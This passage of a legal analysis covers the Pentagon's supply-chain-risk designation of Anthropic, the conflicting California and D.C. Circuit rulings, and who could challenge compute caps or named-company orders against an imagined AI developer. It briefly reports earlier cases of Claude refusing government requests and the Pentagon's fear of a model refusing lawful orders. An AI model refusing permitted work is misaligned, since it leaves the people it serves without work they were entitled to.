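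That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, publicly ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in its AI contracts, and Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on both uses.

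Officials were also worried because an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, which media reports in the court record identify as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro (RedState, *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*, 2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei announced on the 26th that the company could not agree. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving some up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later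 Hegseth posted on X that the company had shown "arrogance and betrayal". He told his department to designate it a supply-chain risk and declared that no business working with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, then wrote a four-page risk memo dated Monday 2 March. Hegseth signed the designations on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

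### Two definitions and two courts

Congress passed the older statute because it feared that hostile suppliers could plant malicious code in military systems. The newer statute is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
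| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology products that agencies buy |
| Where a company sues | Federal trial court, under the APA | D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August | Lost on 25 September |

Under both statutes, the secretary must find that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. FASCSA also normally gives the company notice and a chance to respond first, but the secretary can skip this when there is an urgent national security interest, as Hegseth said there was.

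*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company must file a FASCSA challenge directly in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the notice. Section 3252 has no such clause, so Anthropic challenged that designation in an ordinary trial court in California. It filed both cases on 9 March. In the California case, it could also challenge the two posts and sue the other agencies that had dropped Claude. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the Pentagon's exclusion under FASCSA.

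### Retaliation

Lin ruled on the free speech claim first. The First Amendment forbids officials to punish people for what they say, even by taking away something they had no right to keep. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas rubbish haulier said his county had ended his contract because he criticised its commissioners, and the Supreme Court held that government contractors can bring such claims. The claimant must show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the official action would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The government can still win if it proves it would have done the same without the speech.

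Claimants rarely have evidence of motive as direct as Anthropic's. Both posts attacked the company's ideology. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found no sign that anyone at the Pentagon had raised a supply-chain concern before the dispute became public.

The government replied that it had acted because Anthropic refused the contract term, and that a silent refusal would have created the same risk. This is a serious argument, since the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of Amodei's public advocacy. Lin rejected the argument because the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years while giving Anthropic high security clearances. She also pointed out that signing would not have removed the risk the government described, because the government's lawyers feared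 that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said.

A government has more freedom to react to speech when it acts as an employer or customer than when it regulates. To judge its actions as an employer or customer, courts weigh its interests against the speaker's, using a test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), which involved a teacher dismissed for writing a letter to a newspaper. Lin held that the test did not apply, because a ban on all dealings between Anthropic and military contractors goes far beyond choosing a supplier. She thought Anthropic would win even if the test applied, since Trump's order covered agencies with no role in national security. At the hearing, she had asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

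### A mistake that a warning could have corrected

On due process, Lin followed *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier, and found that the label and the lost right to compete for contracts together met the stigma-plus test. Anthropic knew before it sued that the Pentagon disliked its terms, but it learned the factual grounds for the designation only afterward.

Those grounds contained a basic error. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. According to evidence the government did not dispute, Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new model before using it. By the summer the government's lawyers had dropped Michael's main fear and argued instead that a future model might contain hidden flaws. But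 the Pentagon decides when to install a new model, so Lin saw no emergency that excused the Pentagon from hearing from Anthropic first.

FASCSA aside, this part of the ruling should be the easiest for other American companies to use. Lin noted that the Pentagon could often skip a hearing under section 3252 because the targets would be foreign actors without constitutional rights. Anthropic, however, was a domestic company with a large federal business.

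### When a social media post is final

Agencies usually announce their final decisions in signed documents. The government argued that nobody should have taken Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" literally, because he had no power to impose it. Its lawyers conceded that no statute authorised the ban.

Lin still held that the ban was a final agency action. The head of the department had announced a decision with immediate effect, and contractors who ignored it risked losing military work. Several law firms had already warned clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. Lin reasoned that if orders given without authority could not be final, courts could never review the orders that most clearly exceed an agency's powers. She compared the post to a press release in *CropLife America v. EPA* (2003), in which the Environmental Protection Agency had announced that it would stop considering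 certain pesticide studies on human subjects. The D.C. Circuit treated that release as a binding rule.

Lin considered it "a close call" whether the rest of Hegseth's post was final. He had told his department to make a designation, and it did so four days later. She did not need to decide the point, because the designation was unlawful even if the later documents were the final act.

Courts cannot review a presidential order such as Trump's post under the APA, but they can review the actions of agencies that carried it out. The Treasury, the State Department and six other civilian agencies ordered an end to their use of Claude, most of them within hours. The agencies described this as "internal IT housekeeping". Lin held that the orders were final, since Anthropic had lost those agencies as customers, and that they broke an APA rule against sanctions without legal authority. Five other agencies,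 including NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission, won on this claim because the record did not show that they had made a final decision.

For Tarn, the imaginary developer on a federal blacklist, the content of an announcement would therefore matter more than its form. A minister's post that only expressed anger at Tarn would not be final, but one that told federal suppliers to stop dealing with Tarn immediately probably would be.

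### Why the first designation failed

Michael had argued that Anthropic's terms amounted to an "operational veto" and so met the definition in section 3252. Lin read the section as covering hidden hostile acts, not open disagreement about a contract. She reasoned that any supplier of defence software could in theory slip something harmful into an update, and that Anthropic differed only in that it had asked questions and explained its refusal in public. If that made a supplier a potential adversary, she wrote, the statute's limits would be meaningless.

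Hegseth had also skipped steps that Congress required. He signed a finding that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. His six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss any. The Pentagon's own regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The government called these errors harmless, but Lin disagreed because fuller information might have changed Hegseth's mind.

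Finally, she found that the stated reasons were probably not the real ones. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected a citizenship question on the census because the official explanation did not match the evidence of how the commerce secretary had made his decision. Lin saw a similar mismatch here. The Pentagon wrote up its reasons one business day after Hegseth announced the result. He had just threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude on the grounds that it was essential to national security, and the day after the designation, Michael thought a deal was close. Since April, officials had been discussing with Anthropic how to use Mythos, its new model with strong cybersecurity skills.

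### The claim that failed, and the relief

Anthropic lost outright on its claim that Trump acted *ultra vires*, or beyond his legal authority, in ordering every agency to drop Anthropic's products. Under *Dalton v. Specter*, a claim that a president exceeded a statute is not a constitutional claim, and Anthropic had mentioned the procurement statutes only in passing. Lin held that it had not shown that the president clearly lacked the power. The loss had little effect because Anthropic's free speech and due process claims also covered the order, through the agencies that carried it out.

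The government asked Lin to send the designation back to the Pentagon without cancelling it, as the D.C. Circuit had done in *Hesai*, but she refused. Hesai had proved only a procedural error, whereas Hegseth had gone beyond the statute, and after five months under a preliminary injunction the government could not point to any harm. She held that Anthropic was entitled to have the designation and Hegseth's directive set aside. She also decided on a permanent injunction, because cancelling the Pentagon's acts would not stop agencies from obeying the post by Trump, who was not a defendant.

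None of this forces the government to buy Claude. The Pentagon may choose another supplier and end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

The government had appealed the preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit in April, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the August ruling too. In October, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action in the California case, and the Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

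### One company's losses against national security

In Washington, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a stay, which would have suspended the FASCSA designation until the court decided the case. The court had to consider whether Anthropic was likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm, and whether a stay would hurt the government and the public. It refused the stay on 8 April in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

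The judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and did not say who was likely to win. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm, because it could not recover lost revenue from the government. But they saw the harm as mainly financial. Anthropic had not shown that the designation had silenced it during the case, and Amodei had said publicly that the "vast majority" of its customers would be unaffected. The judges also cited reports that its refusal had been good publicity. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during an armed conflict. They agreed to expedite the case and heard it six weeks later.

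Lin had granted her preliminary injunction thirteen days earlier and had said expressly that the Pentagon could stop using Claude. The D.C. Circuit, however, thought a stay would make the military "prolong its dealings with an unwanted vendor". That is debatable, because a stay would have lifted the designation without ordering anyone to renew a contract. But the designation also kept Claude out of other contractors' work for the Pentagon, which ending Anthropic's own contracts would not have done.

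The D.C. Circuit's way of weighing the harms makes interim relief hard to get for any company officials single out, because it always sets one business's loss against the whole country's security. Judges are more likely to grant relief if they consider the merits first, as Judge Boasberg did for WuXi AppTec, because a designation based on a misreading does little for national security. A trade association challenging a compute threshold could add up the costs to all its members, although the government would also have a wider public interest to cite.

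### What "manipulate" means

Before the hearing, the Pentagon argued that the case was premature (Lyskawa, 2026, *DOD Calls Anthropic's Supply Chain Risk Case Premature*). The judges asked both sides whether the court had jurisdiction and whether the Pentagon had yet taken a specific procurement action that they could review. They evidently concluded that they could hear the case, because on 25 September the D.C. Circuit decided the merits and ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon.

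Judge Katsas, who also wrote the opinion against Changji Esquel, wrote for the majority. Anthropic argued that "otherwise manipulate" covers only hostile acts because it ends a list that begins with sabotage. Katsas held that the test is what a supplier does to a product, regardless of its motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, which changes how it works, so he reasoned that the risk of manipulation was a "certainty". He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". He also thought Lin had reasonably found no bad motive under section 3252, where the word "adversary" implies one.

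The evidence for manipulation was thinner than this suggests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. The majority relied instead on Anthropic's training of the model, its ability to supply updates, and past cases in which Claude had refused government requests, though Anthropic had later resolved them. Lin, by contrast, had found that Anthropic enforced its two restrictions on the Pentagon only by contract and had no technical means of enforcing them. Katsas's reasoning depends on whether the restrictions are in the model or only in the contract, because a contract term does not by itself change how software works.

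According to National Law Review, the majority also rejected Anthropic's other arguments. The judges found that Hegseth could reasonably prefer a "clean break" to a slow review of every system that used Claude. They doubted that the label had hurt Anthropic more than an ordinary termination on the same grounds would have, and noted that its valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion. They considered a chance to respond afterwards sufficient, given the need to act quickly. They also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute. The Pentagon had never punished Anthropic during years of advocacy, and it kept negotiating after Amodei's articles appeared.

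Judge Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" in light of the words before it as limited to subversive or deceptive conduct. She warned that the majority's reading would let officials designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction they disliked. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* wrongly states that she thought Anthropic fell within the definition.

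### How far the rulings conflict

The wording of the two statutes explains why Anthropic could be a supply-chain risk under one and not the other, but it does not explain the constitutional rulings. Lin and Katsas both asked why Hegseth had acted in early March. Lin found that he was punishing criticism, while Katsas attributed his action to a dispute over terms. They may have differed partly because Lin was also reviewing the posts and the government-wide ban, which look more like punishment than the designation does.

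They also disagreed about urgency. Katsas's ruling is hard to reconcile with *Hesai*, in which the same court refused to excuse the Pentagon from giving notice unless it had a particular reason for haste. The Pentagon can answer that Hegseth made a formal finding of urgency under FASCSA, and that Claude was already running in its systems during a conflict.

The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander who relies on Claude needs to know that it will do any lawful task, and nobody can be sure of that by inspecting a model whose workings even its developer does not fully understand. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Rao said at the hearing. On this view, good intentions do not help a soldier whose software refuses an order. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court, makes a related point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's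 Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier reserving control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic's best answer is that the Pentagon could have stopped buying from it. Ordinary procurement rules let the Pentagon end contracts and restrict subcontracts with companies that the government has formally barred. The majority's reading also covers a great many suppliers. National Law Review points out that a software company could "deny" the government access if it can cut off customers for not paying, and could "manipulate" its product if it can send updates. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

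The change from "adversary" to "any person" helps the Pentagon less than it may seem, because it settles only who can pose a risk. Congress may well have wanted to cover American saboteurs as well as foreign ones. What a person must do to pose a risk depends on the meaning of "manipulate". The word's ordinary meaning supports Katsas's reading, and the words around it in the list support Henderson's.

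### The rehearing petition

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court ("en banc"). It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians were among those who supported the petition. The government opposed the petition on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

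Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks one is likely here, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December 2026.

Until it does, the FASCSA designation remains in force. Contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, though the ban does not cover their work for other customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government "only had to win once". An official with two overlapping statutes can lose under one and still exclude a company under the other, a risk that a company facing a single threshold does not have.

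### Which arguments need a single target

Anthropic's two constitutional victories depended on officials having picked it out. Suppose Congress instead required every developer that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP to allow all lawful military uses. Anthropic might object that the law compelled it to do something, but it could hardly say that Congress had passed the law to punish Amodei's essay. It would have no right to a hearing either, because under *Bi-Metallic* a general rule does not require one. (A ban on bills of attainder would not have helped it in March, since officials and not Congress imposed the exclusion.)

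Tarn could still argue about the statutory definition, but the dispute would be much narrower. It could say that its training run stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and a judge could check the logs. Officials would not have to decide whether Tarn was trustworthy or hostile, so they would have less to get wrong.

Anthropic's other arguments do not depend on the government singling out one company. An agency can also exceed its powers, skip a required step or give a false reason when it makes a rule that applies to everyone. The citizenship question in *Department of Commerce v. New York* would have gone to every household, and the press release in *CropLife* affected a whole industry. If the Commerce Department announced a new compute threshold in a post on X and told developers to comply that day, the developers could rely on Lin's reasoning about finality.

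Officials can also retaliate when they enforce a threshold. If California's attorney general fined Tarn, a loud critic of SB 53, for failing to publish its framework, but ignored two quieter rivals that also failed to publish theirs, Tarn would have evidence of a motive. That might not be enough under *Hartman v. Moore* (2006). William Moore, who ran a company that made mail-sorting equipment, had lobbied against the Postal Service's plans. Prosecutors charged him with crimes, a judge acquitted him, and he sued for retaliation. The Supreme Court held that he had to show that the prosecutors lacked probable cause. If courts applied the same rule to civil penalties, Tarn would probably lose, because the state could easily prove its compute, its revenue and the missing framework.

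## Who can sue, when, and what a court can order

Anthropic sued six days after Pete Hegseth signed its designations. A developer that exceeds a compute threshold has no such decision to challenge, so people often conclude that named companies can get into court more easily. To test this, suppose that Tarn, the imaginary developer with 40,000 chips, faces each kind of rule in turn. It plans a 300-day training run that would use 1.04 × 10^27 FLOP.

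In the first case, Congress has barred anyone from training a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, and the Commerce Department can sue violators for civil penalties. In the second case, Congress has set no cap but has let the department restrict developers that endanger national security. The department issues an order that names Tarn and four rivals and forbids them from training models larger than their current ones without its permission. The APA still applies under the statute that authorizes the order.

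### One training run, two rules

Tarn can challenge the cap before it starts the training run if it has evidence that the plan is real, such as contracts for electricity. A start-up with 4,000 of the same chips would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so a judge would probably dismiss its suit because no injury is imminent. Tarn would sue the officials who enforce the cap, and it could rely only on the Constitution. Its equal protection claim would be as weak as one against the state thresholds, so it would probably have to persuade the court that training a model is a form of expression.

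Under the second statute, Tarn has nothing to challenge until the department starts using its power, as the D.C. Circuit held in the TikTok case.

Tarn breaks the law when its run passes 10^27 FLOP on the 290th day, even though no official decides anything that day. The dispute is then likely to be about how to count the FLOP. Tarn might argue that 4 × 10^25 FLOP went to failed experiments and shouldn't count, which would leave its model at 9.97 × 10^26, just below the cap. If the department formally rules that the experiments count, Tarn probably does not have to wait for a penalty before suing, since the peat miners in *Hawkes* could challenge an official ruling about their land at once. Tarn could use the APA to dispute how the department applied the cap, but not the cap itself.

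The five named companies can challenge the department's order as soon as it is issued, on any of the usual APA grounds or under the Constitution. Section 705 of the APA lets a judge postpone an agency's action while the case is pending. In December 2025 a federal judge in Maine used it to halt a drug rebate programme for everyone, including hospitals that had not sued, according to Mondaq's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief*. Section 705 does not apply to statutes, so a company challenging the cap would need a preliminary injunction against the officials who enforce it.

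If the department sues Tarn for exceeding the cap, Tarn does not need standing because it is the defendant. It can dispute the count, the meaning of the statute and the cap's constitutionality. A 2025 Supreme Court ruling helps defendants in this position. The Federal Communications Commission had decided that a law against unsolicited faxes did not cover those received through online services. The Court held that trial judges in civil enforcement cases must still interpret the law for themselves, as SCOTUSblog's *Just the Fax* reports. Justice Kagan dissented, arguing that companies that had passed up an early challenge should not get a second chance (SCOTUSblog).

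Tarn has less scope to challenge the order if the department penalises it for a violation. The APA lets a defendant contest an agency's act unless Congress provided an earlier, adequate and exclusive opportunity to do so. If the statute gave named companies 60 days to sue in an appeals court, as FASCSA does, and Tarn missed that deadline, it may be unable to raise its arguments against the order.

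Many companies settle penalty cases before a judge hears them. For nearly five decades, hardly anyone went to court over the Energy Department's interpretation of the law behind its appliance efficiency standards. The department can encourage companies to settle by offering large discounts on penalties, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Reopens DOE's Rarely Challenged Efficiency Standards*. A compute rule enforced the same way could also go untested in court for years.

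No official can release Tarn from the cap, so it must train smaller models or persuade Congress to lift the restriction. It could also try an old argument in court. In *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), the Supreme Court said that a wartime rent law for Washington might cease to be valid once the emergency behind it had ended. Tarn could argue that 10^27 FLOP was a dangerous amount of compute when Congress chose it and no longer is. Courts today would probably reject this argument because Congress could still have some reason for the cap.

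A named company can ask the department to remove its name. If the department refuses, the refusal is a new agency act, which the company can challenge with new evidence. If the department does not answer, the company can ask a court to compel a decision.

| Moment | Rule | Who can sue | Grounds | Relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a run | Cap | Developers with firm plans to exceed it | Constitution | Injunction for the claimant |
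| Planning a run | Order | Nobody yet | None | None |
| Crossing the line | Cap | Tarn, now at risk of penalties | Constitution; APA if the department rules on its count | Injunction; vacatur of the ruling |
| Being listed | Order | All five companies | Powers, procedure, evidence and reasons under the APA; Constitution | Stay, vacatur or remand; sometimes an injunction |
| Being penalised | Cap | Tarn, as defendant | Count, meaning of the statute, Constitution | No penalty, or a smaller one |
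| Being penalised | Order | Tarn, as defendant | Breach; validity of the order, unless an exclusive deadline has passed | No penalty, or a smaller one |
| Seeking release | Cap | Developers with firm plans to exceed it | Changed facts, a weak argument | Injunction for the claimant |
| Seeking release | Order | A company refused removal or left without an answer | APA, Constitution | A new decision, or an order to decide |

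### Chip makers, cloud providers and customers

Companies that never train a model can also lose money because of a cap. If Tarn planned to buy 80,000 more chips and train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, but cancels the purchase because of the cap, the chip maker can probably sue, based on *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025).

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved California rules that made carmakers sell more electric cars. Fuel producers sued, but the D.C. Circuit found no standing because they had not shown that carmakers would build more petrol cars if the rules disappeared. The Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two. Dewey (2025) explains in *Quick Take* that even one dollar of extra revenue would have been enough, and that the producers did not need affidavits to prove how carmakers would behave. Judges may rely on "commonsense economic principles", although here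 they also had California's own forecast that petrol sales would fall.

Dvoretzky, Rider-Longmaid and Kennedy (2025), in *Supreme Court Rules That Commonsense Economic Principles Can Establish Standing*, point out that the ruling leaves the limits of standing unclear. The Court suggested that a hot dog manufacturer could challenge a ban on selling hot dogs in stadiums, but it is an open question whether bun makers could too. A chip maker or a cloud provider that rents computing power to Tarn is like the hot dog manufacturer. A company that makes cooling equipment for the cloud provider is closer to the bun maker, and should support its claim with sales figures. Even the chip maker could fail to establish standing if chips were so scarce that another buyer took all 80,000 at the same price.

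Customers also have a claim, though a less certain one. In 1990 the D.C. Circuit let would-be buyers of large cars challenge federal fuel economy standards that reduced their choice. A software company that wanted to build products on Tarn's next model could make a similar argument, but the model does not exist yet and its abilities are guesswork.

These claimants also need a legal argument of their own. An APA claimant's interests must at least arguably fall within those the statute protects or regulates. That test is lenient, so a chip maker could probably argue that the department had no power to issue the order. Against the cap, the chip maker can raise only constitutional arguments, and the best of those belong to Tarn. Courts sometimes let a seller rely on its customers' rights, as in *Craig v. Boren* (1976), where an Oklahoma beer seller successfully challenged a law that set a higher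 drinking age for men than for women. But Tarn can easily sue for itself, which gives a judge less reason to let its supplier assert Tarn's rights.

### Rivals and safety groups that want more regulation

Some claimants complain that the government has regulated too little. If the order omits a sixth developer, and that developer wins customers from the five named companies, Tarn, as one of the five, could probably establish standing as a competitor. In *Association of Data Processing Service Organizations v. Camp* (1970), the Supreme Court allowed companies that sold data processing to challenge a ruling that let banks enter their business.

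A safety group that wants the sixth developer added to the list would find it much harder to establish standing. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed an abortion drug could not challenge the rules that made it easier to obtain, because they neither prescribed nor used it. The Court also held that an organisation cannot create standing by spending money to oppose a policy. Justice Jackson complained in *Diamond* that "moneyed interests" appear to get relief more easily than ordinary citizens, and *Diamond in the Rough*, a law journal article, makes the same criticism.

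A large group might have a better chance of establishing standing if it can estimate how many of its members would be harmed. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group challenged exemptions for a chemical that damages the ozone layer. The D.C. Circuit found standing because the group had nearly half a million members, each with about a 1 in 200,000 risk of developing skin cancer as a result, so two or more would probably get it. Nobody has an estimate as good for the extra danger from one unlisted AI developer, and the court has since been wary of claims based on small increases in risk.

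Even a claimant with standing may be unable to get a court to review the government's inaction. In the leading case, *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection had asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs it had not approved for executions. The agency refused, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, because agencies are better placed to weigh priorities and resources. The same presumption might defeat a group's suit to make the department name a sixth developer.

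Congress can rebut the presumption by giving the agency guidelines to follow. In *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975), a statute provided that the labour secretary "shall" sue if he found probable cause to believe a union election was unlawful, and the Court allowed a limited review of his reasons for refusing. A statute that required the department to name every developer meeting certain criteria would therefore be easier to enforce than one under which it "may" name them.

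A claimant can also ask a court to compel an act that an agency has wrongly withheld. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that judges can compel only a discrete act that the law requires. Conservation groups had sued the federal land agency for failing to protect possible wilderness areas in Utah from off-road vehicles, but the Court held that the agency's general duty to preserve the land did not qualify. A court therefore could not enforce a duty to "keep AI safe", but it should be able to enforce a duty to review the cap by 1 January each year. California's Department of Technology has a similar duty to make yearly recommendations on the state's thresholds, although a claimant would have to enforce it under state law.

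If an agency set the threshold, the better route for a safety group is usually a petition for rulemaking. The APA lets any interested person ask an agency to make, change or repeal a rule. *Heckler* expressly did not address refusals to make rules, and *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) settled that courts can review them. In that case, the EPA had refused a 1999 petition from private organisations to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, partly because it preferred other climate policies. The Court called its review "extremely limited" and "highly deferential", but it ruled against the agency because the refusal had to be based on the statutory question of whether the gases endangered public health or welfare. The Court did not order the EPA to regulate, and the agency did not find that the gases were dangerous until December 2009, under a new president.

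If the Commerce Department had set the 10^27 figure under a national security statute, a safety group could petition it to lower the cap to 10^26 and attach evidence that algorithms have improved. A refusal that discussed only the needs of industry would be vulnerable to challenge in court. The group would still need standing, and might look for a state to join it, since the Supreme Court gave Massachusetts "special solicitude" as a state that was losing coastline. The group could not use this process to change a number that Congress had written into the statute itself.

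In the EU, a claimant can sue an institution for failure to act if it has not defined its position within two months of being called on to act. Sweden won such a case in 2015. EU law required the Commission to adopt scientific criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals by December 2013, but the Commission missed the deadline because it wanted to study the economic effects first. The General Court held that the duty was clear, precise and unconditional. The AI Act sets no deadline for updating the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so a government suing over a failure to update it would have a harder case.

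A private group or rival would struggle to get an EU court to hear a case seeking to make the Commission designate another company's AI model. In *Star Fruit v Commission* (1989), a Belgian banana trader could not make the Commission take legal action against France over its import rules. The group or rival would likewise be asking for a decision addressed to another party.

### Striking out a name, and leaving a number in place

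If Tarn wins its case against the order, a judge can set aside Tarn's entry and leave the other four in place. The APA's definition of an agency action includes "the whole or a part" of an order, and the order still works without Tarn. A cap can't be split this way because it doesn't work without its number, and a judge who replaced 10^27 with 3 × 10^27 would be choosing a policy. Likewise, under *Norton*, when the law requires an agency to act but leaves the manner to its discretion, a court "has no power to specify what the action must be".

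A court can, however, restore an earlier cap. If the department raised a cap it had set itself from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP without explaining why, and a safety group with standing sued and won, vacating the increase would normally restore the 10^26 cap.

Courts do not always set aside an unlawful agency action. In *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), a uranium processor challenged its share of the commission's annual fees. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the commission had not properly explained its choices, but it sent the rule back and left it in force. The court considered how serious the defect was and how disruptive it would be to make a change that the commission might soon reverse. It thought the commission might well be able to justify the fees with better reasons, and would then have trouble recovering any money it had refunded.

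This test makes a court more likely to leave a flawed compute cap in place than a flawed company listing. If the department had set the cap and explained it badly, vacating it for six months would let a developer with 200,000 of Tarn's chips exceed it in 58 days, and the department could not undo that training run by giving a better explanation later. If the department had named Tarn because it misread a document, cancelling that one entry would disrupt little. Procedural errors fall in between. Hesai, for example, won on a procedural error but stayed on the Pentagon's list.

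### Who benefits from a win

Courts can vacate only agency actions, so if Tarn persuaded a judge that Congress's cap was unconstitutional, it would get an injunction instead. Under *Trump v. CASA*, that injunction would probably free Tarn but not its rivals. A class action is unlikely to help the rivals, because a class must normally be too large for its members to join one lawsuit. The government could also decline to appeal, which would keep the question from the Supreme Court and leave the cap in force for everyone else.

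*CASA* has not ended broad injunctions. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) counts 34 cases with nationwide injunctions against the second Trump administration in about five months before the ruling and 16 in the year after. It lists possible reasons for the fall besides the ruling, including fewer executive orders.

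The justices left open whether vacatur must be just as narrow. On the traditional view, a vacated act has no legal effect on anyone, so if the department had no power to issue its order at all, a win by Tarn would also free the four rivals. The Justice Department argues that the APA's instruction to "set aside" an unlawful act means only that courts should disregard it in the case before them. The Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) gives the example of a bank that successfully challenges a capital rule for all banks. On the narrow view, the court would stop the agency from enforcing the rule against that bank but not against the others.

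In October 2026, the government asked the Supreme Court to adopt the narrow view in a case about medical bills. As a fallback, it asked the Court to require claimants to justify vacatur, which would make remand without vacatur more common, according to WilmerHale's *Universal Vacatur Returns To The Supreme Court* (2026). The Court had not agreed to hear that case by mid-November. It has agreed to hear another case, on deportations to third countries, with argument scheduled for its December session, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026). That case concerns whether an immigration statute rules out vacatur, so it may not settle the general question.

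The chip maker has more at stake in this argument than Tarn. An order protecting only the chip maker would not help it, because the department was never going to penalise it. Nachmany (2025), in *Vacatur as Complete Relief*, warns that unregulated third parties could have no remedy if "set aside" means only "disregard". One answer is that complete relief for the chip maker requires lifting the restriction on its customers, and *CASA* allows an order that benefits others incidentally. The same reasoning would also be the chip maker's best argument for relief from a statutory cap, which a court cannot vacate.

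### When winning removes someone else's exemption

If the cap exempts federally funded training runs and Tarn proves that the exemption violates equal protection, the court could either free Tarn from the cap or remove the exemption. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), consultants who wanted to make automated calls to mobile phones challenged a federal ban that exempted calls to collect debts owed to or backed by the government. The Supreme Court found that the exemption violated the First Amendment and removed it, leaving the ban in place, so the consultants still could not make the calls.

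Judges ask what Congress would have wanted if it had known about the defect. In *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017), the law made it easier for unmarried American mothers than for unmarried American fathers to pass citizenship to children born abroad. The Court applied the stricter rule to mothers too from then on, until Congress could decide. Courts would probably assume that a Congress worried about dangerous AI would rather give up an exemption than the cap.

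Tarn has a slightly better chance against the order. If the department didn't explain why it named Tarn but not a similar rival it had also considered, the court would send the decision back. The department could then remove Tarn, add the rival or write better reasons.

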